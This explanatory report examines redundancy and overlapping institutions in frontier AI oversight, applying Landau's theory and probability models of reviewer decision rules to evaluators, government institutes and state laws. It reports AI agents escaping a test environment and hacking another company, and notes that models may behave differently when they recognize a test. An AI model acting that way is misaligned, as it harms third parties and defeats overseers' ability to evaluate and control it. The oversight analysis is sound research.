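# Redundancy and institutional overlap in the oversight of frontier AI

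## What is redundancy in oversight, and who oversees frontier AI?

Redundancy in oversight means having more overseers able to do a task than the task would need if none of them ever failed. Engineers build spare systems into aircraft in case one fails, and in 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that government agencies with duplicated and overlapping duties also make a system fail less often, because one can catch what another misses. His argument is relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An overseer here is any person or body that checks a frontier developer (a company that builds such systems) or its models, from inside or outside the company.

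Developers themselves appeal to redundancy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the company's reasons for inviting outsiders to assess its models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six AI governance arrangements, lists redundancy among the things an institution needs if it is to weaken gradually under stress rather than collapse all at once. It is harder to say whether frontier AI oversight has much redundancy at present, because that depends on who tests for what.

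### A model with a hidden danger

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a toxic chemical. The model refuses when someone asks for the chemical by name, but helps when the request is split into ordinary-looking chemistry questions. A tester who tries only the direct request will judge the model safe.

The case is invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a US government testing center. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that in most cases they answered even when they had recognized a possible harmful use. Their answers were right only about half the time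 (roughly 67% for the best model), and making a weapon takes much more than answering a question. Still, a tester who used only openly harmful requests would have seen less of this behavior.

A miss is an overseer's failure to notice or report a real danger. A false alarm is an objection to something safe, as when a tester delays a harmless model because it explains a chemical reaction found in any school textbook.

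If a second overseer, such as an outside laboratory, repeats the chemistry test that the developer's safety team has run, the redundancy is duplication, because both have the same task. Overlap occurs when the tasks are different but partly coincide, for example if a government institute tests the model for national security threats in general, including chemical weapons.

Having many overseers is not enough for either. Rost credits the American use of algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing with structural redundancy, because several scoring tools compete and each jurisdiction chooses its own, so no single failure spreads across the country. This protection is real, but it does not by itself give any one defendant a second check on the score, and the chemistry model needs a second check on the same case.

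It also matters whether the two overseers' errors are statistically independent, meaning that one's miss does not change the chance that the other misses. This is separate from organizational independence, which means being free of the developer's money and control. A charity that takes nothing from the developer but uses the developer's list of blunt questions is organizationally independent, but it will probably miss what the safety team missed. A second team on the developer's payroll that writes its own questions may well find the danger, though its managers might not let it tell anyone.

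### Parallel overseers and chains

Overseers work in parallel when any one of them can catch the error. If the safety team, an outside evaluator and a government institute all test the chemistry model, and each can raise the alarm effectively, the danger gets through only when all three miss it.

Steps form a chain when a failure at any one of them makes the whole process fail. The outside evaluator's test helps only if the evaluator has access to the right version of the model, asks the right questions, reads the answers correctly, and gets the result to someone with authority over the release, and that person acts on it.

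Most real oversight mixes the two, so a simple count of overseers can mislead. Three testers who report to the same executive work in parallel, but their warnings all go through that one person. The difference matters in a current lawsuit. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping. No court has ruled on this. Extra reviewers might have helped if staff missed the signs, but if managers ignored the signs, extra reviewers would just have given them more warnings to ignore.

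Outside testers can also share a weakness if they all have the same limited access. Until recently, they often saw only the final checkpoint (the version of a model saved at the end of training), shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests can miss dangers. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model internally, long before release. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently in it. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour and was seeking a place inside developers when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its reasoning still holds, because adding another tester of the same final checkpoint does nothing to prevent harm that has already happened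 inside the company.

### Defence in depth and vetoes

Defence in depth, which is easily confused with redundancy, means protecting against a harm with layers that do different jobs. For the chemistry model, the layers might be training that teaches it to refuse, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and staff who watch for suspicious accounts.

Guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026 layers different safeguards. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance's ten voluntary practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should give AI agents only the access their work requires, expect them to find any remaining gaps, and be able to shut them down quickly. Access restrictions and a shutdown switch are separate layers because they do different jobs. The guidance also recommends independent external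 auditors, and an auditor who rechecks the access restrictions would add redundancy within that layer.

The right word depends on the task. If the task is to find out before release whether the model helps with poisons, the filter can't replace a tester because it doesn't test the model. If the task is to keep the instructions away from a novice, the pre-release test and the filter are two chances to prevent the same harm.

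Redundancy also differs from a system of vetoes, in which several bodies can each block an action, whether or not they are looking for the same thing. If a privacy regulator and a chemical-safety regulator must both approve a model, each holds a veto, but they provide no redundancy because they check for different things. Five testers who all warn about the chemistry model do provide redundancy, but the developer can still release it. In May 2026 the US administration was considering requiring government clearance for certain frontier models, which would have been a veto. National Law Review reported that one official had compared the requirement to drug approval. The testing agreements that the government has signed with developers are voluntary.

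The decision rule sets how many overseers must object before a release or a training run stops. If one objection is enough, overseers who work in parallel to catch dangers become a series of approvals for the developer. All of them must approve the release, so a single false alarm holds up a safe model.

### Who oversees a frontier model in December 2026

The developer's own safety team is the first overseer and usually sees the most. It answers to managers and a board, who can hold back a release but also want the company to succeed.

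Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's models, usually by agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR unpublished internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

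In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to go further by embedding outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work on these terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators get less than METR does. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs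 approval to publish. Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on a handful of models, starting in early December, and says the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's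 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's announcement as saying that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. In the terms used above, these conditions put OpenAI at several links in each assessor's chain.

Critics saw this as a retreat from Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher,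 though the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Transluce's own account is better evidence than either side's rhetoric, and it supports the critics on access.

The United States has a testing center inside the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons, when developers agree. Its position looks uncertain. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's account and so weaker evidence, puts the budget at $10 million a year and reports that the center has stopped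 publishing its safety assessments. The center did help write the October guidance. In August, the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The UK AI Security Institute likewise tests models before release with the developers' cooperation. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has since August 2026 allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine developers that refuse. It does not approve models before release.

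American states have moved ahead of Congress. According to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, says that under California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. California can also use its general laws. Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, and Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how the company works.

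| Overseer | What it may see | Who pays | Can it stop a release or training run? | Voluntary, or required by law in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team and board | In principle, everything the company holds | The developer | Yes, through managers or the board | Mostly voluntary; California requires large developers to publish a safety framework |
| Third-party evaluators such as METR | Models before release; some internal documents and interviews | METR raises its own funds | No | Voluntary |
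| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR: close to what risk staff see; others less | Anthropic pays Faculty; nonprofit pilots use their own funds | No | Voluntary |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Selected models and records, with a different scope for each assessor | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing | No | Voluntary |
| US center (CAISSI) | What developers agree to share | US government | No | Voluntary |
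| UK AI Security Institute | What developers agree to share | UK government | No | Voluntary |
| European Commission | Documents on demand; the model itself | EU budget | It can seek restriction or withdrawal in the EU, backed by fines | Required |
| California | Published frameworks; reports of critical incidents | State government | Only by asking a court | Required since January 2026 |
| New York | Nothing yet under its new law | State government | No | Law takes effect January 2027 |
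| Illinois | No audit results yet | State government | No | Audits begin in 2028 |

Few of the bodies in the table's ten rows would provide a second look at the danger from the chemistry model. OpenAI's four assessors are studying whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether the company would notice. None of them is assigned to find out what a novice could learn about poisons. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, so it checks the company's reasoning but does not necessarily test the model again. CAISSI and the British institute might test for the danger directly, if the developer gives them the model in time. California would read the developer's safety framework, and perhaps an incident report afterwards.

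## Why did Martin Landau argue that duplicated agencies make government more reliable?

Several of the bodies that oversee frontier AI test for similar things, and many public administrators would call that waste. Martin Landau thought that judgment was often mistaken. He made his case in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", published in *Public Administration Review* in 1969, when he taught at the City University of New York.

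### The ideal of an administration without spare parts

Reformers of American government had long held that each task should belong to one agency, and they saw duplication as bad design. Landau described their ideal as an organization whose units were "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable". Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a blog post on military procurement, quotes the passage and gives an example from the 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced a planning system that set out all of the Pentagon's weapons projects together. If the Navy and the Air Force were each developing a fighter, analysts could spot the duplication and replace both projects with a single best design.

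A reader commented on the post that McNamara's analysts had also supported the nuclear triad (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines), because they judged that the Soviet threat made redundancy necessary. The point is fair, since planners who disliked duplication still funded it where they could not tolerate failure. The dispute was therefore about how often to fund duplication.

Reformers objected to duplication because of accountability as well as cost. According to *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, the political scientist Herman Finer argued in 1941 that democratic government rests on clear lines of command and control. If two agencies share a task and it goes wrong, each can blame the other, and voters may not know whom to punish. Landau's argument is about preventing failures, so it does little to answer Finer's worry about who takes the blame for them.

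### The argument step by step

Landau began his article with an emergency landing. Soon after take-off the pilot announced a mechanical failure, and the man in the seat behind Landau said that this was where his luck ran out. The plane landed safely. The pilot told Landau afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder, but that he had made up for it with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant. His argument that the same holds for government has four premises and a conclusion:

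1. Any part of an organization can fail, however good its staff.
2. In an organization without spare parts, one part's error spreads to the parts that depend on it, and nobody can detect the error.
3. Unreliable parts can form a whole that is more reliable than any one of them, if there are enough spares.
4. Government agencies are like such parts.
5. Therefore, removing a duplicate agency can make government more likely to fail.

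The first premise is hard to deny. Small failure rates build up along a chain, which is a problem for reformers who accept that premise but would improve each agency instead of adding spares. Acquisition Talk calculates that if a process has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole process works only about 37% of the time.

The second premise matters most for oversight. A later post, Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), quotes Landau's claim that if an organization had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect its errors. Detecting an error requires something to compare it with. Language is another of Landau's examples. If a telegram arrives with one letter missing, the reader can usually restore it because spelling and grammar rule out most alternatives. In a code where every combination of letters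 is a word, a wrong letter would produce a different word, and the reader would not notice. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Redundancy*, a reference entry on systems theory, counts such spelling rules as redundancy, along with sending a message twice or through two channels.

According to Acquisition Talk, the Defense Department was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and nobody would have known that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million if SpaceX had not built the Falcon 9. The comparison is loose, since military satellites often go to higher orbits, but it shows how a sole supplier's prices can look normal until there is a second supplier.

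Still, Landau's claim is too strong, because people also detect errors when the harm arrives, as when a bridge cracks or patients get sicker. The case for a second overseer is much stronger when finding out this way would be terrible, as with an AI model that helps novices make poison, than when it would be tolerable, as with buses that run late.

The third premise came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. If three components do the same calculation and a fourth passes on the majority's answer, two working components can outvote a faulty one. The component that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann replicated the voting and carried each signal on a bundle of lines instead of a single one. With large enough bundles, he could make errors as rare as he liked. He assumed that the components were fairly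 reliable and failed independently.

Landau concluded from this that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. If one agency misses a problem one time in ten, two independent agencies will both miss it one time in a hundred, and three will all miss it one time in a thousand. Strictly speaking, the risk of failure changes geometrically, falling by a factor of ten with each added agency, while reliability rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%.

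Landau needed examples involving people to support the fourth premise, and one was the American constitution. It divides power between branches of government, between two legislative chambers, and between the states and the federal government, so several bodies can correct the same mistake. The political theorist Stephen Holmes similarly argues that constitutions took root mainly as an answer to human fallibility, and he rejects the usual view that they were an answer to tyranny.

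But redundancy in constitutions can also have drawbacks. Two chambers give a country two chances to stop a bad law, but either one can block a good law, since both must agree before it passes. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, a chapter on the safeguards that hold federations together, describes a related danger. Safeguards can punish too often as well as too rarely, and punishing too often increases frustration with the whole system.

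### Why a partly different body can be better than an exact copy

Landau's pilot had no second rudder, so he used other parts of the plane that had their own jobs but could also do some of the rudder's work. In this report's terms, this is overlap, and Landau thought it made aircraft adaptable as well as reliable. An exact copy helps only if it survives whatever broke the original. An agency with a different main job is more likely to survive, and it may also be able to handle a problem that nobody planned for.

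In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight and disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, which the industry had thought could not fail together. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and most of the people on board survived the crash landing. The spare hydraulic systems didn't help, but the engines could partly replace them even though their main purpose was to push the plane forward.

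A similar case occurred on the ground that same year, when an earthquake closed the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy the lesson from the Loma Prieta earthquake* recounts how drivers switched to other bridges and many commuters took the trains that run through a tunnel under the bay. The tunnel had a huge amount of unused capacity, which an auditor looking for savings the week before might well have listed as waste.

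Landau was also impressed by living organisms, whose networks are highly redundant and which he considered far more reliable than anything people can build. He quoted von Neumann's observation that organisms can diagnose errors as they occur, readjust to limit the effects, and then correct or block the faulty part. This requires much more than keeping a spare in storage. For agencies to do the same for each other, they must be able to see when another has failed and have the authority and skill to step in.

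Landau also wanted agencies to differ so that governments could learn from the results. He argued that any plan a government puts into effect is an experiment, because nobody knows beforehand whether it will work. If several agencies follow competing strategies separately and at the same time, the government can compare how they turn out. If it commits to one strategy early, it has nothing to compare that strategy with, and managers act as if they know things they do not. Exact copies of an agency would not allow this comparison, because they would all try the same plan.

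### Jonathan Bendor's test on buses and trains

Landau supported his argument with an analogy and some examples, but he had not shown that redundant agencies work better. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor set out to test this, and in his book *Parallel Systems* (1985) he restated the argument as claims that evidence could contradict. An earlier version of the work is the fourth volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley. Landau, Chisholm and colleagues (1980) wrote the first volume, so the test came from people already sympathetic to the idea.

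Bendor examined three American cases to test two hypotheses. The first was that agencies competing to plan a transport system would search harder for alternatives. The second was that passengers would have more reliable service through all sorts of disturbances if separate agencies ran overlapping services.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran trains through some of the same territory. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had serious mechanical trouble and labor disputes. Yet the two together were more reliable than either alone. Bendor attributed this to the agencies' almost complete independence, which meant that a failure in one did not impair the other.

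Washington, D.C., had a single agency for both buses and trains, yet its service was better than Bendor expected, which suggests that redundancy is not the only way to become reliable. He gave most of the credit to the system's conservative technical design. The agency's weakness was its management. Top managers apparently saw finishing the new rail system as their mission, and for several years they gave too little support to an old and ailing bus system, which hurt bus passengers.

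The third case was about planning in Minneapolis–St. Paul, where two regional agencies proposed rival transport designs and argued over them in public. The rivalry drew attention to the basic choices, gave the state legislature time to think, and made it less likely that planners had settled on an answer before they began. Neither side had imagined the final design at the start. However, the dispute became too personal, and Bendor recommended formal due process rules for such contests.

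Three cases can't settle the question, and the cities differed in much more than the number of their agencies. Washington's first trains had been running for only about four years. But the results are informative, partly because Bendor reported one that went against his hypothesis. Washington shows that a government can sometimes get reliability by building one system carefully, as Landau's opponents would have advised.

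The Bay Area case supports Landau most strongly, but it is a poor guide to oversight. Passengers notice at once when the trains stop and can take a bus instead, but when a safety tester misses a danger, nobody knows that a backup is needed. Minneapolis is a closer match because two expert bodies examined the same question and a third body with authority heard both. That arrangement improved the debate, but this does not prove that the chosen design was better.

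### Are agencies really like components?

Landau's fourth premise is the weakest. Von Neumann's proof applies to components that fail independently, and Landau's geometric claim depends on the same condition. But agencies often share a budget process, political leadership, a pool of recruits and a set of textbooks. The two Bay Area agencies were nearly independent, but Bendor had to establish this, and it doesn't follow that any other pair would be.

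Von Neumann's machine also settled disagreements simply, by majority vote. Government has no equally simple method. When Minneapolis's two agencies disagreed, someone had to judge between them, and that judge could be wrong. Engineers have had a similar problem with voting circuits, which can fail too. According to NASA, early designers triplicated the smallest components and had circuits vote on the results. As components improved, the voting circuits became a relatively larger source of failure, and it made more sense to triplicate whole memories or arithmetic units, with less voting equipment for each. A careless minister who has to judge between two good agencies can be a source of failure in the same way.

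Unlike the components of a circuit, agencies can also disagree about what counts as failure. Every engineer will agree that a circuit has failed if it outputs a zero when it should output a one, but two transport agencies can each think that the other's plan is the mistake. As Michael Ting observed in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), earlier work on redundancy took agencies' actions as given, although agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politicians who appoint them.

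Landau could reply that the differences between agencies and circuit components sometimes work in his favor. Civil servants can sometimes notice that a neighboring agency has failed and learn to do its job, which a circuit can't do. This is a good reason to take overlap seriously. But if agencies are better than components in some ways and worse in others, nobody can use von Neumann's theorem to calculate how reliable a group of agencies is, and researchers have to check the premise case by case, as Bendor did.

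### The objection from cost

The traditional objection to duplicated agencies is that they waste money. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), the Georgetown law professor Michael Doran describes this as the dominant view among scholars. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to replace the government's many anti-poverty programs with cash grants. American law reflects the same view. A 2010 statute requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to look for duplicative programs every year and recommend which to merge or abolish.

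Its first report, in 2011, found more than 100 federal programs for surface transportation, 82 for teacher quality, 80 for economic development and 47 for employment and job training. More than a dozen agencies shared responsibility for food safety. Such programs cost more than their budgets show, because someone has to coordinate them, and badly coordinated programs can interfere with each other.

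Landau admitted that protecting a system against every failure might be prohibitively expensive, but he thought that the geometric gains in reliability usually kept costs manageable. A hypothetical example shows when this holds. Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 billion, and that a single agency fails to prevent it one year in ten. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A second, independent agency cuts this to $10 million, which saves $90 million. A third saves another $9 million, and a fourth less than $1 million. If each agency costs $20 million a year to run, the second saves more than it costs, but the third does not.

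So the geometric claim supports a spare or two for ordinary tasks, not 82 programs. But if the disaster would cost $100 billion, a third and a fourth agency are also worth paying for. This fits the reader's account of McNamara's analysts, who kept three ways of delivering nuclear weapons. All of these figures assume that the agencies fail independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, even the second may not be worth its price.

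Merging agencies may also save less than reformers expect. In Washington, Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money. The agency did save several million dollars a year by cutting bus routes that ran alongside the new railway, but passengers could have used those routes if the trains stopped.

Doran reports a more recent defense of duplication, from legal scholars who apply Landau's kind of reasoning to poverty relief. In 2009 the federal government spent over $66 billion on food stamps and $52.8 billion on a tax credit for low-paid workers. The scholars argue that one program's failure should be independent of the other's, so poor families are safer with both. This is only partly convincing, since a single budget deal in Congress could cut both programs. But the tax credit goes only to people with earnings, so someone who loses a job may lose the credit and still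 get food stamps. As in Landau's case for overlap, the programs protect the family because they have different conditions.

### Redundancy by accident

Doran asks why Congress creates so many redundant programs. He assumes that legislators don't usually weigh the merits of redundancy, and he argues that it arises "by accident rather than by design" from the committee system. Congressional committees have overlapping jurisdictions, and each wants to protect and extend its own. A new program helps a committee do that, even if another committee's program already serves the same purpose. Committees can also block amendments on the floor and dominate negotiations between the two chambers, so it is hard for a majority to remove what they have added.

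In 2010, for example, Congress passed a financial reform law after critics had blamed the recent crisis partly on fragmented and overlapping regulation. The law added new agencies to the existing ones. Doran doesn't claim that committees explain everything. *Understanding parallel structures in public administration* (2014), a study of a Swiss case, considers other causes, including officials who want bigger budgets.

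Landau's argument is weaker if committees create programs to expand their jurisdiction and hand out favors to constituents and interest groups. In that case, there is no reason to expect backups where a failure would do the most harm, and no one will have made sure that the programs are independent.

Duplication introduced for a bad reason can still make government more reliable. Bay Area transit is the best example. In the third volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, Seymour Adler traces how a regional political movement produced a bus district in the mid-1950s and a larger rail district around it in 1957. He treats both as outcomes that could have been different. Bendor later found that these agencies were more reliable together than apart.

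Doran sees some good in the committee system because it encourages legislators to specialize, which makes Congress better informed. His preferred reform would keep redundancy in the design of programs and discourage it in their implementation. Committees would still develop rival proposals but would have less power to push all of them into law. This would preserve the kind of competition that Bendor saw in Minneapolis but give up the protection he saw in the Bay Area, where passengers needed a second working service when one stopped.

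Landau needs to show only that nobody should abolish an agency merely because another does similar work, without first asking what would happen if the remaining one failed. He doesn't have to defend every duplicate that Congress has created. Given Doran's history, defenders of redundancy can't assume that an agency is a useful spare merely because it exists. Frontier AI's overseers also came out of many separate decisions by companies, charities, states and national governments. Nobody chose them as a set, so one would have to check each pair to learn whether either overseer would catch what the other missed.

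## How much does another overseer add?

Landau's calculation of how quickly extra agencies reduce failure makes two simplifications. It counts only misses, although each extra overseer can also raise false alarms, and it assumes that overseers err independently. A hypothetical release decision shows how much each simplification affects the result.

### Three reviewers and three decision rules

Suppose three reviewers test an AI model before its release. Each has a 20% chance of missing the danger if the model is dangerous, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it is safe. These numbers are made up. Suppose for now that the reviewers' errors are independent.

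If any one reviewer can stop a release, a dangerous model is released only when all three miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a safe model is released only when all three pass it, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. The developer has to hold back the other 14.3% of its safe models.

If two of the three reviewers must object to block a release, a dangerous model is released when at least two miss the danger. Exactly two miss it 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and all three miss it 0.8% of the time, for a total of 10.4%. By the same method, safe models are wrongly blocked 0.7% of the time. If all three must object, a dangerous model is released when any reviewer misses the danger, which happens 48.8% of the time.

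| Who must object to stop the release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer working alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | About 0.01% |

Requiring all three reviewers to object catches far fewer dangers than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring two of the three to object misses fewer dangers than a single reviewer would and also raises fewer false alarms. Adding reviewers can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but once there are three, changing the rule reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

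For larger panels, suppose that each of n reviewers objects with probability p. The chance that at least m of them object is the sum, for every j from m to n, of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. In the example p is 0.8 for a dangerous model and 0.05 for a safe one.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses this formula to study committees that accept or reject investment projects. It shows that requiring more approvals from a committee of fixed size makes it less likely to accept any project, good or bad. It also points out that if reviews cost nothing, an organization could easily make perfect decisions. In the example, nine independent reviewers come close to this if three must object, letting out only 0.03% of dangerous models and holding back only 0.8% of safe ones. If one objection were enough,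 the same nine would hold back 37% of safe models, so the number of objections required should rise as the panel grows.

### The best rule depends on the stakes

According to Sah and Stiglitz, how many approvals a committee should require depends on how common bad projects are, how much they lose, how much good ones earn, and whether reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project or reject a good one. A simple majority is best when reviewers are equally prone to both errors and the average project would break even. If the average project would lose money and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one, the committee should require more than a simple majority. For AI oversight, this would mean letting a minority of reviewers stop a release.

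The imaginary reviewers are more prone to misses than to false alarms, so we still need to compare the harm each error does. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous. Moving from the two-of-three rule to the any-one rule stops a further 9.6% of dangerous models and a further 13.5% of safe ones. There are 99 safe models for each dangerous one, so the stricter rule is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 140 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. This could easily be true if the danger is that the model helps people make poison, but it probably isn't if the danger is that it gives bad tax advice.

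The stricter rule would also be hard to keep, even where it was the right one, because a manager who has seen many false alarms may not take the next objection seriously. About 14 of every 15 releases it stopped would be of safe models, while under the two-of-three rule more than half of the stopped models would be dangerous.

### NASA and the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* identifies the immediate cause as a decision to launch in cold weather, which impaired a seal in one of the booster rockets.

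In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann (1993) extended Landau's work to cover both kinds of error and used the result to study NASA before and after the accident. For NASA, a miss means launching an unsafe shuttle, and a false alarm means keeping a safe one on the ground. If several offices must all approve a launch, any one of them can prevent a disaster, but any one can also hold up a safe flight. If approval from any one office is enough, safe flights leave on time, but unsafe ones are also more likely to launch.

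This complicates Landau's advice. A spare helps when a plane loses its rudder or a city loses its trains, because any working substitute can do the job. But when the right decision is to wait, an extra route to approval makes failure more likely. Anyone proposing redundancy therefore has to say which failure it is meant to prevent.

Four years later, Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale in the United States, with particular attention to the FDA's handling of AIDS treatments. Politicians tell such agencies not to hold back important technology, but also expect them to prevent every major accident. An agency handling dangerous technology should not always favor caution, because a false alarm can lead to deaths as well as financial losses when patients with a fatal disease are waiting for a good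 drug.

Challenger also shows that the rule on paper may differ from the rule in practice. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice, and the launch went ahead.

In the release example, suppose managers act on a warning only 70% of the time. Then 44% of dangerous models are released with one reviewer, and 31% with three independent reviewers under the any-one rule. Adding more reviewers cannot get this below 30%, because managers ignore 30% of warnings however many reviewers give them. Outside evaluators of frontier AI are in this position because they cannot stop a release.

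An agency also needs an estimate of the danger to choose a rule sensibly. Jones argues that NASA had stopped making such estimates. During the Apollo program, engineers calculated a very high probability of a fatal accident, and managers ended the risk analysis to avoid alarming the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a risk that was unknown and too high. Without an estimate, an agency can't tell whether a miss, weighted by its likelihood, is 14 times or 140 times as bad as a false alarm.

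NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) discusses how organizations that manage risky technology can fall into "cycles of failure". The trade-off between errors suggests one way this could happen. Just after a disaster, people fear another, so an agency gives more people the power to stop a launch. As years pass without an accident, people see the delayed launches but not the disasters that were prevented, and the agency faces pressure to relax its rules.

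### When reviewers share a blind spot

In June 1982, volcanic ash clogged all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean and shut them down. They restarted only when the plane descended below the ash cloud. The plane could fly on one engine, and *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts how engineers had thought losing all four so unlikely that pilots learned to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The shutdown was a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness makes several parts fail at once.

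Engineers multiply failure rates as Landau did. Downer explains that this lets them claim failure rates as low as one in 100 million, which are too low to confirm by testing. Without enough tests, nobody can directly check whether the parts fail independently either. Overseers pose a similar problem, because measuring how often two reviewers miss the same danger requires finding the dangers that both missed.

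Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use ten imaginary AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time to show how much correlation between failures matters. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

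Most groups of overseers are presumably somewhere in between. The common-cause model describes this middle ground with two numbers. Let g be the chance of a shared miss, in which every reviewer overlooks the danger for the same reason. Let q be the chance that a reviewer misses it separately when there is no shared miss. Then one reviewer misses the danger with probability

g + (1 − g)q

and k reviewers all miss it with probability

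g + (1 − g)qᵏ

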